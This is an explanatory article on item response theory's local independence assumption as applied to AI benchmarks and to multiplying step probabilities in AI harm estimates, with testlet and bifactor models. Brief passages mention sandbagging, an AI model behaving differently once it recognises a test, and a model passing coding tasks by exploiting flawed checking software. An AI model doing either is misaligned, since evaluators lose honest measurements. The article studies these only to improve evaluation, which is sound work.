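# Local independence violations among AI evaluation items and their effect on estimates of harm

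## Local independence and its use in estimates of harm from AI

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical framework for analysing tests. It models the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly, based on the test taker's unobserved ability and properties of the question, such as its difficulty. One of its assumptions is local independence, which means that once one knows a test taker's ability, success on one question gives no further information about success on another. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of knowledge and psychological traits, laid the foundations of IRT in the 1960s for tests taken by humans. Researchers now also apply it to AI, treating the model as the test taker and the benchmark as the test.

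The same assumption matters when people estimate harm from AI. They often break a harmful event into steps, give each step a probability of success, and multiply the probabilities. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together for reasons other than the AI system's ability, the product can be far from the true probability.

### AI models as test takers

For example, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 prompts. Each prompt is an item, meaning one scored task or question, and each response scores 1 or 0. On the benchmarks of harmful requests, a 1 generally means the model refused, and on a benchmark of truthfulness it means the model answered truthfully. "Ability" is a loose term here because such tests measure dispositions as well as skill, but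 the mathematics is the same for both.

To these scores they fitted the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, a standard formula in IRT:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular AI model succeeds on a particular item, and θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item has two parameters, which give the formula its name: its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a. When ability equals difficulty, P is exactly one half. The higher the discrimination, the faster P moves away from one half as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds about 73% of the time; with a = 2, it succeeds about 88% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so some items separate stronger from weaker models far better than others.

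Ability has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually give ability, θ, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across test takers, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory*. A test taker with an ability of 1 is then one standard deviation above the average, but we can't tell from that number alone what the test taker can do in the world.

Ability estimates stay on the same scale when different AI models answer different items, so an evaluator can use fewer items by choosing the most informative ones for each model. On several of the eight safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover a model's score on the full benchmark.

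### What the assumption requires

Write X₁ for the result on item 1, X₂ for the result on item 2, and so on up to item J, and let x₁, x₂ and the rest stand for any particular pattern of ones and zeros. Local independence is the condition that

P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_J = x_J | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(X_J = x_J | θ)

where the vertical bar means "given". At a fixed ability, the probability of a whole pattern of results equals the product of the probabilities of the single results. Statisticians call this factorisation.

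The usual way of estimating ability requires local independence. Suppose an AI model succeeds on items 1 and 2 and fails item 3. Under local independence, the probability of that pattern is P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × (1 − P₃(θ)), and the evaluator estimates ability as the θ that maximises it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which selects benchmark items to suit each language model, estimates ability by maximising a product of this kind. If items 1 and 2 are the same question in slightly different words, the second success adds almost no evidence, but it enters the product as if it were independent evidence. Kang, Liu and Ying (2017), in *A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model*, list the known consequences of ignoring such dependence, which are biased item parameters and a test that appears more precise and reliable than it is.

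Checks for abuse of a test can also depend on local independence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for sandbagging, where an AI model changes its behaviour because it has recognised a test, with a statistic that compares a model's responses with those expected at its estimated ability. The statistic uses the probability of the whole response pattern, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual responses. If items are dependent, a cluster of failures that sandbagging didn't cause can look less probable than it is.

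A weaker version of the assumption concerns only pairs of items. *Goodness-of-Fit Methods for Nonparametric IRT Models* (Sijtsma, Straat and van der Ark, 2015) defines weak local independence as zero covariance between any two items at fixed θ. Full local independence implies weak local independence, but the converse is false. In a contrived example, suppose that at some fixed θ, items 1 and 2 each have a one-half probability of being correct, independently of each other, and item 3 is correct exactly when the results on items 1 and 2 agree. Any two of the items are then independent, so their covariance is zero. But all three are correct with probability one quarter, whereas full local independence would require one eighth, the product of their individual probabilities.

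Real items will rarely follow such a neat pattern. The example still matters for harm estimates because they concern the chance that every step succeeds. Kang and colleagues point out that even the indices designed to find local dependence detect only violations of the weak form. An evaluator who finds no dependence between any pair of items has therefore learned something useful about the test, but less about the probability of a long run of successes.

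### Correlation across models and correlation at fixed ability

The classic illustration of local independence, from Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry's *Latent Structure Analysis* (1968), is an imagined survey of 1,000 people on whether they read two journals, A and B.

| Group | People | Read A | Read B | Read both | Expected to read both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 260 | 200 |
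| High education | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Low education | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In the whole sample, readers of A are much more likely than other people to read B (52% against 28%). When the sample is split by education, readers of A are no more likely than others in their group to read B. The overall association arises only because educated people are more likely to read each of them. According to *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, the word "local" emphasizes that the correlation is zero among people who are all at the same point.

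In IRT, ability plays the role of education. Suppose half of a set of AI models are weak and succeed on each of two items with probability 0.2, while the other half are strong and succeed with probability 0.8. Across all the models, each item has a success rate of 0.5, so if the items were independent, the probability of succeeding on both would be 0.25. The actual probability is 0.34, the average of 0.04 for the weak models and 0.64 for the strong ones. Under IRT, items should correlate across models in this way, and a test relies on that correlation to measure ability.

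Local independence is violated if strong models that all have the same θ succeed on both items 72% of the time instead of 64%. Ability cannot explain the excess because it does not vary within this group, so something else must link the items, such as a text that both draw on. The correlation between two items' results at a fixed ability is called the residual correlation, and here it is 0.5. Any association that remains at fixed ability is local dependence. Sijtsma and colleagues call it positive when the covariance at fixed θ is above zero and negative when it is below.

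*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both kinds of correlation with the roles reversed, holding the question fixed and varying the respondent. Eight language-model classifiers each judged 20 prompts from a safety dataset, 100 times per prompt. Pooled over prompts, the classifiers' answers can correlate strongly, since some prompts are hard for all of them. Within a single prompt the answers should be independent, and the test found no evidence against this for 19 of the 20 prompts. One rejection in 20 is about what chance would produce. The test is fairly undemanding, though, because separate calls to separate classifiers have little in common except the prompt.

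The same is largely true of one AI model that attempts two items in separate runs with nothing carried over, because the randomness in one run cannot affect the other. Residual correlation appears in comparisons of different AI models that have the same θ but different strengths and weaknesses, or when two items share a run.

Residual correlation also depends on which abilities the analyst holds fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in their models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. An analyst who described each AI model by one overall safety score would find a lot of residual correlation, part of which would disappear with a better description of the model's abilities. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the θ they use is enough to explain the correlation between items. In *AI Cartography*,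 Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) list local independence among the implicit assumptions behind compressing many item results into a few leaderboard scores.

### From item results to a probability of harm

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems have long drawn their calculations as trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and splits at each later event into success and failure. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards to the events that could produce it, joining them with gates. An AND gate's output event occurs only if all its input events occur, while an OR gate's output event occurs if at least one of them does. If two inputs A and B are independent, the AND gate's output has probability P(A) × P(B), and the OR gate's output has probability P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Security analysts use a similar diagram called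 an attack tree, in which an attacker must complete one of possibly many series of steps.

AI risk modellers have adopted this approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two components of risk modelling: building plausible causal pathways from a hazard to a realised harm, and assigning distributions of probability and impact to each step. A harm path is a sequence of events that must all occur for a harm to follow. In a fault tree, these events are placed under an AND gate.

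Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the probability of such a path from benchmark results. The evaluator first estimates θ from the item results, which already assumes local independence among the items. The evaluator then uses ability to estimate the probability of success at each step. If a step closely resembles a benchmark item, the 2PL formula gives this probability directly. More often, someone has to judge it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a procedure in which cybersecurity experts look at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve, then estimate how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to achieve a given step. This procedure uses the solved tasks instead of θ to represent ability. Finally, the evaluator multiplies the step probabilities. If each probability depends on ability alone, multiplying them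 assumes local independence again, this time among the steps.

The second use is riskier because dependence changes the product over steps itself. In the estimate of ability, dependence among items mainly affects item parameters and error bars, and an evaluator can limit the damage by adding unrelated items. Even if benchmark items are independent at fixed ability, the steps of a real attack may be strongly dependent because they are all directed at one target through one piece of software.

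When the ability of an attacker's model is uncertain and local independence holds, the probability of completing every step is calculated by multiplying the success rates at each ability level and then averaging over levels. Suppose an attacker has either the weak or the strong model from above, nobody knows which, and two steps have the same success rates as the two items. Multiplying first gives the correct probability of 0.34, whereas averaging first gives 0.5 for each step and a product of 0.25. Chen and colleagues give the likelihood that IRT software commonly maximises, which follows the same order, multiplying over items at each ability before averaging over abilities.

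### Marginal and conditional step probabilities

With ability now held fixed, one AI model makes 100 attempts at a two-step attack. The harm requires both obtaining an administrator's password and entering a backup server. The password makes the server easier to enter, but the model can also get in through a software flaw. The model obtains the password in 50 attempts and enters the server in 40 of those. In the 50 attempts without the password, it enters the server 10 times.

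The marginal probability of a step is its chance of success averaged over everything that is not fixed, including the outcomes of earlier steps. For the server, it is 50 out of 100, or 0.5. The conditional probability is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, which for the server is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying the password's probability by the server's conditional probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which matches the 40 attempts in 100 that succeeded at both.

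If taking the password instead trips an alarm, the model might enter the server in 15 of the 50 attempts with the password and in 35 of the 50 without it. Both marginal probabilities are still 0.5 and their product is still 0.25, but only 15 attempts in 100 succeed at both steps. Because the marginal probabilities are the same in both cases, even perfect measurements of them couldn't distinguish one case from the other.

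For a path of n steps, with S₁ standing for success at step 1 and so on, the general rule is

P(all steps succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The probability that every step succeeds always equals the product of each step's probability of success given success at all earlier steps. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs no assumption about independence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) start from this product in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a set of nine risk models from SaferAI and its collaborators. At a fixed θ, the product of the marginal probabilities is guaranteed to give the same result if local independence holds, because each step's conditional probability then equals its marginal probability.

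The exact rule depends on accurate inputs. An evaluator may test the server step on its own, from a starting point unrelated to the password, and an expert asked about the server given the password may in practice think only about servers. Either may then supply a marginal probability mislabeled as conditional, and the product can have the same error as before.

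## Why evaluation items depend on each other

Two items can have a residual correlation because their results share a cause that the ability estimate leaves out, or because one result affects the other. To tell whether the same link would exist in a real attack, an evaluator needs to know the mechanism as well as the size of the correlation.

### Shared causes and direct effects

In *Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory*, Chen and Thissen (1997) distinguished underlying dependence from surface dependence. Underlying dependence comes from a trait that the IRT model omits. Suppose several items in a cybersecurity benchmark involve Windows machines. If two AI models have the same θ but one is much better with Windows, that one will tend to do better on all of these items. Surface dependence comes from items so similar in content or position that test takers respond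 to them alike. In the extreme case, as Kang and colleagues explain, the result on the later item repeats the result on the earlier one regardless of the test taker's ability.

Local independence fails even when one result only sometimes copies another. Suppose that at some θ, a model has a 0.6 chance of success on each of two paraphrases of a question. If there is a 0.5 chance that the second result copies the first, and the two are otherwise independent, the chance of succeeding on both is 0.48, compared with 0.36 under local independence.

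Ida Marais and David Andrich proposed a different pair of terms in 2008. Their "trait dependence" means the same as underlying dependence. Their "response dependence" means that the result on one item changes the chance of success on a later one. In their version of the mechanism, as described by Han (2022) in *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit*, a success lowers the difficulty of the later item by a fixed amount, and a failure raises it by the same amount. If the later item has a discrimination of 1 and would otherwise have a 50% chance of success, a one-unit adjustment raises that chance to 73% after a success and lowers it to 27% after a failure.

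*On the Modeling of Local Dependence* (Noventa, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response dependence from surface dependence. Response dependence has a direction. For example, a step that reads a file has to come after the step that writes it, whereas two paraphrases, which have surface dependence, can be swapped without changing anything.

Links between the items themselves, called surface dependence, can also be very strong. Noventa and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Houts and Edwards that an omitted trait must influence items far more than the main ability does to produce as much correlation as moderate to strong surface dependence.

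### Yen's ten causes

These terms describe how a correlation arises, but not where an evaluator should look for one. In 1993, the psychometrician Wendy Yen gave a more practical list of ten causes, which *Local item independence in large scale international assessments* (Skuza, 2018) sorts into those related to the items, the test takers and the administration of the test. Yen was writing about students, but most of her causes have a plausible counterpart in AI evaluation.

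| Related to | Cause | What happens with students | Plausible counterpart with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Item or response format | Some students handle a particular layout better | A model often breaks the required answer format |
| Items | Shared passage | Special knowledge of the passage helps on all its questions | Several tasks use one codebase or document |
| Items | Content, knowledge and abilities | Several items cover the same part of the curriculum | Several items need one programming language |
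| Items | Item chaining | One answer changes the chance of getting the next right | A step uses the output of an earlier step |
| Items | Explanation of a previous answer | Students must justify an answer they have just given | A model must justify its own earlier answer |
| Test takers | Practice | Students have practised some types of item | Some types of item appeared in a model's training data |
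| Test takers | Fatigue | Tired students do worse on the last items | A model does worse late in a very long run |
| Administration | Speededness | Students run out of time | A run uses up its budget |
| Administration | Outside help or interference | A teacher helps, or a disruption affects a group of items | A model finds answers online, or the test server fails |
| Administration | Scoring rubrics or raters | One rater marks a group of items | One grading model marks a group of items |

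Some of these causes come from the test and would be absent in a real attack. A grading model that scores one writing style too highly links the scores of all the items it marks, but no grader determines whether an attacker's steps succeed. *Detecting local item dependence* cites a related distinction between dependence that is a side effect of test design and dependence that comes from solving the items. A residual correlation measured on a benchmark may therefore be higher than the correlation between steps in a harm path. It may also be lower, because benchmark designers often try to keep items separate.

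### Tasks that share material

In psychometrics, a testlet is a group of items that share material or a setting. A testlet in an AI evaluation might be ten bugs in one codebase, five attacks on one simulated company network, or a set of questions about one long document.

Shared material makes items locally dependent only when it helps or hinders some AI models more than others with the same θ. If a codebase is equally awkward for every model, its items are just harder, and the difficulty parameter b already accounts for this. But one model may have seen the codebase in training and navigate it easily. Another may compile it incorrectly, and then fail to fix bugs that it could have fixed elsewhere. Each model's advantage or handicap affects all the items in the group, so success on one bug is evidence of success on the others even when θ is known. The size of this advantage or handicap is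 the testlet effect.

Items on unrelated subjects can still depend on each other if they share an answer format. If 50 such items all require output in a strict format, a model that often gets the format wrong will do worse on all of them than its ability predicts. Shortcuts that work on only some items can also create dependence. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices*, which concerns a reasoning test for humans, mentions that an alternative strategy may be available for only some of the items. In a coding benchmark, one group of tasks might share flawed checking software, and a model that finds the flaw would pass the whole group without fixing any bugs.

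Starting a fresh run for each item prevents a crashed server or corrupted file from affecting several items at once, but the model keeps what it learned about the codebase in training.

Residual correlations can also look better established than they are, because test takers may depend on each other. Jin and Jeon (2018), in *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence*, give the example of groups of students who share answers during a test. In AI evaluation, the obvious concern is models derived from the same base model. If the base model happens to be good at two particular items, 20 models derived from it may be too, and an analyst could mistake one peculiarity for 20 independent observations of a link between the items.

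### When a scaffold violates the assumption

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold connects the model to the outside environment and structures its reasoning and planning (*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, 2026). *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five common scaffold components: an instruction to plan, access to tools, a working memory, instructions for structured reasoning and a prompt to reflect after each step. Each can be on or off, so these five alone allow 32 configurations of the same model.

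Whether a scaffold violates local independence depends on what θ describes. Suppose θ describes the model and scaffold together, so that one language model in two scaffolds counts as two test takers. If a scaffold helps by the same amount on every item, measured on the ability scale, it raises the pair's θ and creates no residual correlation. Adding ten percentage points to every item's success rate wouldn't quite meet this condition, because the same change in θ moves some items' success rates more than others.

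A scaffold that helps on some groups of items more than others leaves residual correlation. For example, a set of model-scaffold pairs might all have the same θ but different tools. Half have a good web browser and succeed on 90% of web items and 30% of debugging items. The other half have a good debugger and succeed on 30% of web items and 90% of debugging items. Every item then has a success rate of 0.6 across the set, so local independence implies a 0.36 chance of succeeding on any two. The actual chance is 0.45 for two web items and 0.27 for a web item and a debugging item.

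If θ describes only the language model and scaffolds vary, even a scaffold that helps equally on every item causes dependence, because θ doesn't include the scaffold's effect. Suppose a model succeeds on each of two items with probability 0.8 in a good scaffold and 0.4 in a poor one, and the two scaffolds are equally likely. If both items run in the same scaffold, the model succeeds on both with probability 0.40, the average of 0.64 and 0.16. If someone picks a scaffold separately for each item, the probability is 0.36, which is what local independence requires.

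One remedy is to include the scaffold in the IRT model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits each agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. This removes the correlation that comes from a scaffold's general quality, but not the correlation in the browser and debugger example. The paper's estimates of model ability agree closely with those from runs in one fixed scaffold. This is encouraging, but overall abilities can agree even if scaffolds affect particular groups of items quite differently.

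Analysts can make a similar choice about the environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) estimates capability (θ) separately for each pair of model and environment, so a model's general advantage in one environment is part of its θ for that environment. If an analyst instead used one θ per model for all environments, the same advantage would appear as local dependence among the items from that environment.

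If every model runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold's average effect becomes part of the items' difficulty, and the benchmark results may look locally independent. This can mislead someone estimating harm, because an attacker may use a different scaffold, and will probably use the same one for most of the attack. An evaluator who doesn't know which scaffold the attacker will use should treat it like an unknown ability, multiplying the success probabilities of the attack's steps within each possible scaffold and then averaging across scaffolds.

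### Steps that depend on earlier steps

In a task chain, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so the steps can depend on each other even if the model, scaffold and environment are fixed. The simplest link is carried state, meaning anything an earlier step leaves behind, such as a file, a password or an open connection to a server.

An earlier step is a prerequisite if a later step is impossible without its result. Noventa and colleagues give the example that someone who has mastered ½ + ⅓ must also have mastered 2 + 3, but not the other way round. Apart from lucky guesses and slips, nobody gets ½ + ⅓ right and 2 + 3 wrong. Multiplying the marginal probabilities of steps in a chain of prerequisites therefore counts the earlier step twice. If an agent logs in to a server in half of its runs and copies a file in 80% of those, the marginal probability of copying the file is 0.4. That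 is already the probability of doing both, so multiplying it by the 0.5 probability of logging in wrongly gives 0.2.

An error in one step can make later steps more likely to fail without making them impossible. A language model reads its context before each action, and that context usually includes a record of the run so far. If the model wrongly concludes early that a server runs Linux, that conclusion stays in the context and can lead to a series of useless commands. A correct early conclusion also stays there and helps with later steps. This effect is called response dependence, and its strength depends on how often the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

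Evaluation items can depend on each other because evaluators often limit an agent's time or its tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. As Jin and Jeon note about timed tests, a test taker who fails to reach one item also fails to reach those after it. If the evaluator scores every unreached step as a failure, the scores understate the agent's ability at the later steps, some of which it might have completed with a larger budget. But when the evaluator is estimating the probability that an attack succeeds within the same budget, it is correct to count an unreached step as a failure.

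### Negative dependence

Local dependence can also be negative, so that a test taker who does unusually well on one item will probably do unusually poorly on another. Yen's example was a student who puts extra effort into one section of a test and has less time for another. The same can happen to an agent when several steps share one token budget. Suppose an agent uses most of its tokens on step A in half of its runs, giving it a 0.8 chance of success at A and a 0.2 chance at step B. In the other half, it uses most of them on B and the chances are reversed. Each step succeeds in half of all runs, so if the steps were independent, both would succeed in 25% of runs, but both succeed in only 16%.

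A shared budget can also cause positive dependence. An agent that has used much of its budget on step A may be stuck, in which case it is likely to fail at A and has little left for B. The direct effect of one step on the next can also be positive or negative. The agent may learn something useful for the next step from a failed attempt, while a success may trip an alarm, as with the stolen password in the earlier example.

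Some negative dependence follows from the way analysts define ability. In the browser and debugger example, all the pairs had the same overall θ, so those that did better than expected on web items had to do worse than expected on debugging items. Brian Habing and Louis Roussos argued in 2003 that positive dependence within a testlet must be accompanied by negative dependence. Skuza examined five waves of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds, and found that negative dependence was more common than positive. He saw some signs of selective effort but thought most of the negative dependence was more likely a mathematical artefact of the kind Habing and Roussos described.

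Even an artefact of this kind can distort a harm estimate. For a harm path with one web step and one debugging step, an evaluator who relies on overall θ will calculate a probability of 0.36, but the true probability for that group of pairs is 0.27.

### Several abilities and local dependence

Local dependence is different from multidimensionality, which means that a test measures more than one ability. Noventa and colleagues explain that items measuring several abilities can be independent once the analyst holds all of those abilities fixed, and that items can depend on each other even when they measure only one ability, if they affect each other directly. Evidence of a single dimension is therefore not enough to establish local independence, although *Differential Item Functioning of the Mini-BESTest Balance Measure* reports that many psychometricians treat it as enough.

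Edwards and Houts define local independence relative to the abilities in the analyst's model, so adding an omitted ability to the model removes the dependence that its omission caused. But an extra ability poorly describes the dependence that arises when one step writes a file and the next step reads it.

Part of the confusion comes from a traditional definition of a test's dimensionality as the smallest number of abilities that an analyst must hold fixed to make the items locally independent. Under this definition, two paraphrases of one question can add a dimension to a test, though few people would call "getting this question right" a separate ability. Noventa and colleagues cite Edward Ip's (2010) result that a multidimensional IRT model can be empirically indistinguishable from a one-dimensional model with local dependence, so the data may not show whether a separate ability is involved.

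To investigate why the results of two steps are correlated, evaluators can run the same AI agent through both steps 100 times from an identical starting point. This is mostly impossible with human test takers, who remember earlier attempts. The model's knowledge and skills are the same in every run, so they cannot make the two results vary together across runs. Any correlation must come from something within the runs, such as carried state, a shared budget or a server that sometimes crashes. To test whether carried state is responsible, evaluators can replace the first step's output with a correct one and see whether the second step succeeds more often.

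An ability that θ omits matters mainly when an evaluator uses θ to predict the probability of success at each step. If the evaluator instead measures each step with the exact model and scaffold an attacker would use, the success rates already reflect what that agent is unusually good or bad at. They still don't reflect how the output of one step would affect the next.

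## Statistical models for dependent items

Psychometricians have built several kinds of IRT model that do not assume local independence. Some add an unobserved variable that raises or lowers an AI model's performance on a whole group of items, some let the result on one item change the probabilities for the next, and others include correlations between items without modeling their cause. Several of these can fit the same benchmark about equally well but predict different behavior from an AI model on a new target, so the choice among them affects estimates of harm.

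### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added one term to a standard IRT model so that it could describe a test with both testlets and independent items. In the logistic form it is

logit P = a(θ − b + γ)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The equation is the 2PL model written on this scale with an added term, γ (gamma). This term is the testlet effect, and each AI model has a separate γ for each testlet. An AI model with γ = 1 on a particular codebase handles that codebase's bugs as if its ability were one unit higher. If a = 1 and the AI model's ability equals a bug's difficulty, its probability of fixing the bug is 73% when γ = 1 and 27% when γ = −1.

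The testlet model assumes that γ is normally distributed across AI models, with mean zero and variance σ², and that it is independent of ability and of the same AI model's γ on other testlets. Items are independent again among AI models with the same θ and the same γ. Some papers, including *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests* (DeMars, 2006), subtract γ instead of adding it, which is equivalent because the distribution is symmetric around zero.

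The variance σ² measures the strength of the local dependence. If it is zero, every AI model has γ = 0 and local independence holds. If σ² and the variance of ability are both 1, AI models differ as much in their knack for the testlet as in overall ability. Each testlet can have its own σ². *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (Luo, 2018) reviews simulation studies that used testlet variances of up to 2.

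Bradlow and colleagues were partly concerned with adaptive tests, which stop once the estimate of ability looks precise enough. A model without γ overstates the precision, so the test may stop too early. An adaptive AI benchmark could also stop too early after drawing several items from one codebase.

### Converting σ² to a correlation

One can convert σ² into a correlation by assuming that each attempt at an item produces an unseen score, a(θ − b + γ) + e, and succeeds when that score is above zero. The term e is random noise, separate for each item. If e follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3 (about 3.29), the probability of success is exactly the one in the testlet model.

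At a fixed θ, the unseen score varies because of γ and because of e. Two items in one testlet have the same γ but different noise, so with a = 1 the correlation between their unseen scores is

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

At σ² = 1, the correlation is 1/4.29, or about 0.23. It also depends on the items' discriminations. If both items have a = 2, γ contributes 4 to the variance instead of 1, and the correlation rises to 0.55.

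The correlation between pass/fail results is lower because a pass or fail carries less information than the underlying score. For items with a = 1 and σ² = 1, it is 0.17 when the difficulty equals the AI model's ability and 0.12 when the items are two units harder. Anyone comparing a published σ² with a residual correlation measured from pass rates therefore needs to check which scale each figure is on.

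| σ² | Correlation of unseen scores (a = 1) | Correlation of results when ability equals difficulty | Approximate slope of the averaged success curve, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The last column applies when an evaluator wants to predict success on a testlet whose γ is unknown. The evaluator has to average over the possible values of γ, which pulls the probability towards one half. If an AI model's ability is two units above an item's difficulty, it succeeds 88% of the time when γ = 0. A γ of 1 would raise that to 95%, but a γ of −1 would lower it to 73%. Because the drop is larger than the rise, the average over the whole distribution is 84% when σ² = 1.

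The averaged curve is therefore flatter than the original. A standard approximation treats the logistic curve as a normal curve stretched by a factor of 1.702, the constant that Luo uses to convert between the two. Under this approximation, averaging multiplies the slope for a = 1 by 1/√(1 + σ²/1.702²), which is 0.86 at σ² = 1. This slightly overstates the slope near the middle of the curve, where exact averaging gives a factor of 0.83.

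γ therefore affects both the probability for one item and the probability for several. Suppose two bugs each have a difficulty two units above the AI model's ability, and σ² = 1. Setting γ to zero gives each bug a 12% chance and the pair a 1.4% chance. Averaging over γ for each bug separately gives the correct 15.5% for each, but multiplying those averages gives 2.4% for the pair, when the correct figure is 4.0%. To get 4.0%, the evaluator multiplies the two probabilities at each value of γ and then averages the products, just as with an attacker of unknown ability.

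### Estimating σ²

Different parameter values can fit the data equally well, so an analyst must constrain the model before estimating σ². Adding 1 to every AI model's γ on a codebase and 1 to the difficulty of every bug in it changes no probability, so the analyst sets the mean of γ to zero. Giving θ its usual variance of 1 is enough to fix the unit of measurement. The same discrimination multiplies θ and γ, so both are measured in that unit, and σ² can be estimated from the data without a further constraint.

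Evidence for σ² comes from comparing items in the same testlet with items in different testlets. If AI models' results on two bugs in one codebase are more strongly associated than their results on two bugs in separate codebases, σ² is above zero. A benchmark with only one codebase doesn't allow this comparison. θ and γ then appear only as a sum, so a high score could come from either.

Models need further constraints when items share causes at more than one level. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, studied 1,983 students who took computer-generated reading tests over two years. A student's bad day could affect every article read that day, while finding one article unusually easy would affect only the questions on that article. Their model gives each student an effect for each day and another for each article, and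 requires the article effects within a day to add up to zero. Without that constraint, a good day could be mistaken for a run of easy articles. The same structure would suit an AI evaluation in which each scaffold works through several codebases.

Even if σ² is identifiable in principle, a benchmark may be too small to estimate it. The γ of a single AI model is estimated from only a handful of results. If θ and all the difficulties were known exactly, with a = 1 and σ² = 1, five items of middling difficulty would still leave over 40% of the original variance in that AI model's γ unexplained. DeMars, whose testlets also had five items, warned that estimates of individual testlet traits were likely to be unstable. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) shows that a trait is not identifiable at all when too few items measure it.

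Because σ² is a variance across AI models, the precision of its estimate depends mainly on the number of models, and adding items to each testlet can't make up for having too few. If an evaluator could observe γ directly for 20 unrelated AI models and found a variance of exactly 1, the 95% confidence interval for σ² would run from about 0.6 to 2.1, which corresponds to a correlation of unseen scores between 0.15 and 0.39. The uncertainty would be greater with real data, because analysts see only passes and fails, and many of their AI models are related.

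Luo simulated 30-item tests with six testlets of five items and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 test takers, sample sizes that psychometricians consider normal. The three estimation methods he compared recovered the parameters about equally well, but estimation sometimes failed to converge when both the sample and σ² were small. His smallest sample was more than twice as large as that of the safety benchmark study described earlier, which included up to 192 language models.

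Part of the difficulty is that the testlet model has an unobserved quantity for every combination of test taker and testlet. *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* (Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke, 2021) proposes leaving these quantities out and estimating the covariance between items in a testlet directly. In its simulations, this was more accurate when testlets had few items, when there were few test takers or when dependence was weak, which are all common in AI evaluation. *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* takes the same approach to ability, replacing each person's θ with a common covariance among that person's responses.

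Discrimination can be hard to separate from an added group effect. *CurveShift* (2026) examines whether more recent AI agents do better on hard tasks than their ability predicts. Its analysis includes a discrimination for the hard tasks and a separate bonus for recent agents on those tasks. But recent agents also tend to have higher ability, and a higher discrimination already predicts that able agents will do better on hard tasks. Raising the discrimination and lowering the bonus, or the reverse, therefore has little effect on the fit. The paper attributes this to the data, not to a failure of the fitting software. A testlet effect is a different kind of term, but the same trade-off could arise if only strong AI models attempted a particular testlet.

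Adding a γ for every conceivable group is also risky. *Confirming Testlet Effects* points out that modelling negligible effects increases the error in the other estimates. The most useful of the checks it compared was to fit a model with every suspected testlet, remove one testlet's effect, and see whether the fit got worse. In these comparisons, criteria that penalise extra parameters produced fewer false positives than significance tests did.

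### The bifactor model

The testlet model multiplies γ by the same discrimination as θ. An item that separates strong from weak AI models sharply must also be sharply affected by the peculiarities of its testlet. The bifactor model removes this restriction:

logit P = a₁θ + a₂η + d

Here η (eta) is a trait specific to the item's group, with a variance of 1. Each item depends on ability θ, with slope a₁, and on exactly one group trait, with slope a₂. The intercept d is higher for easier items. In the usual version, all the traits are independent of each other.

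Substituting γ = ση turns the testlet model's a(θ − b + γ) into aθ + aση − ab, which is the bifactor form with a₁ = a, a₂ = aσ and d = −ab. The ratio a₂/a₁ equals σ for every item in the testlet, which is why Rijmen (2009), in *Three Multidimensional Models for Testlet-Based Tests*, describes the testlet model as a bifactor model with proportional slopes.

DeMars reports that Li, Bolt and Fu questioned this proportionality in 2004, since one might expect items that depend heavily on the testlet trait to depend less on general ability. They let the two slopes vary independently and found that the model fit their data better. In a coding benchmark, fixing one bug might require familiarity with the repository's odd build system and little else (say a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 1.2), while another bug in the same repository is a hard algorithmic problem (a₁ = 1.4 and a₂ = 0.3). The testlet model would need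 σ = 2 for the first and σ ≈ 0.2 for the second, but it allows only one value for both.

The bifactor model can also describe negative dependence within a group of items. In the earlier example of agents with either a good browser or a good debugger, if η represents the balance between the two tools, web items can have positive a₂ and debugging items negative a₂. Fox and colleagues note that the ordinary testlet model cannot describe negative dependence because a variance cannot be negative.

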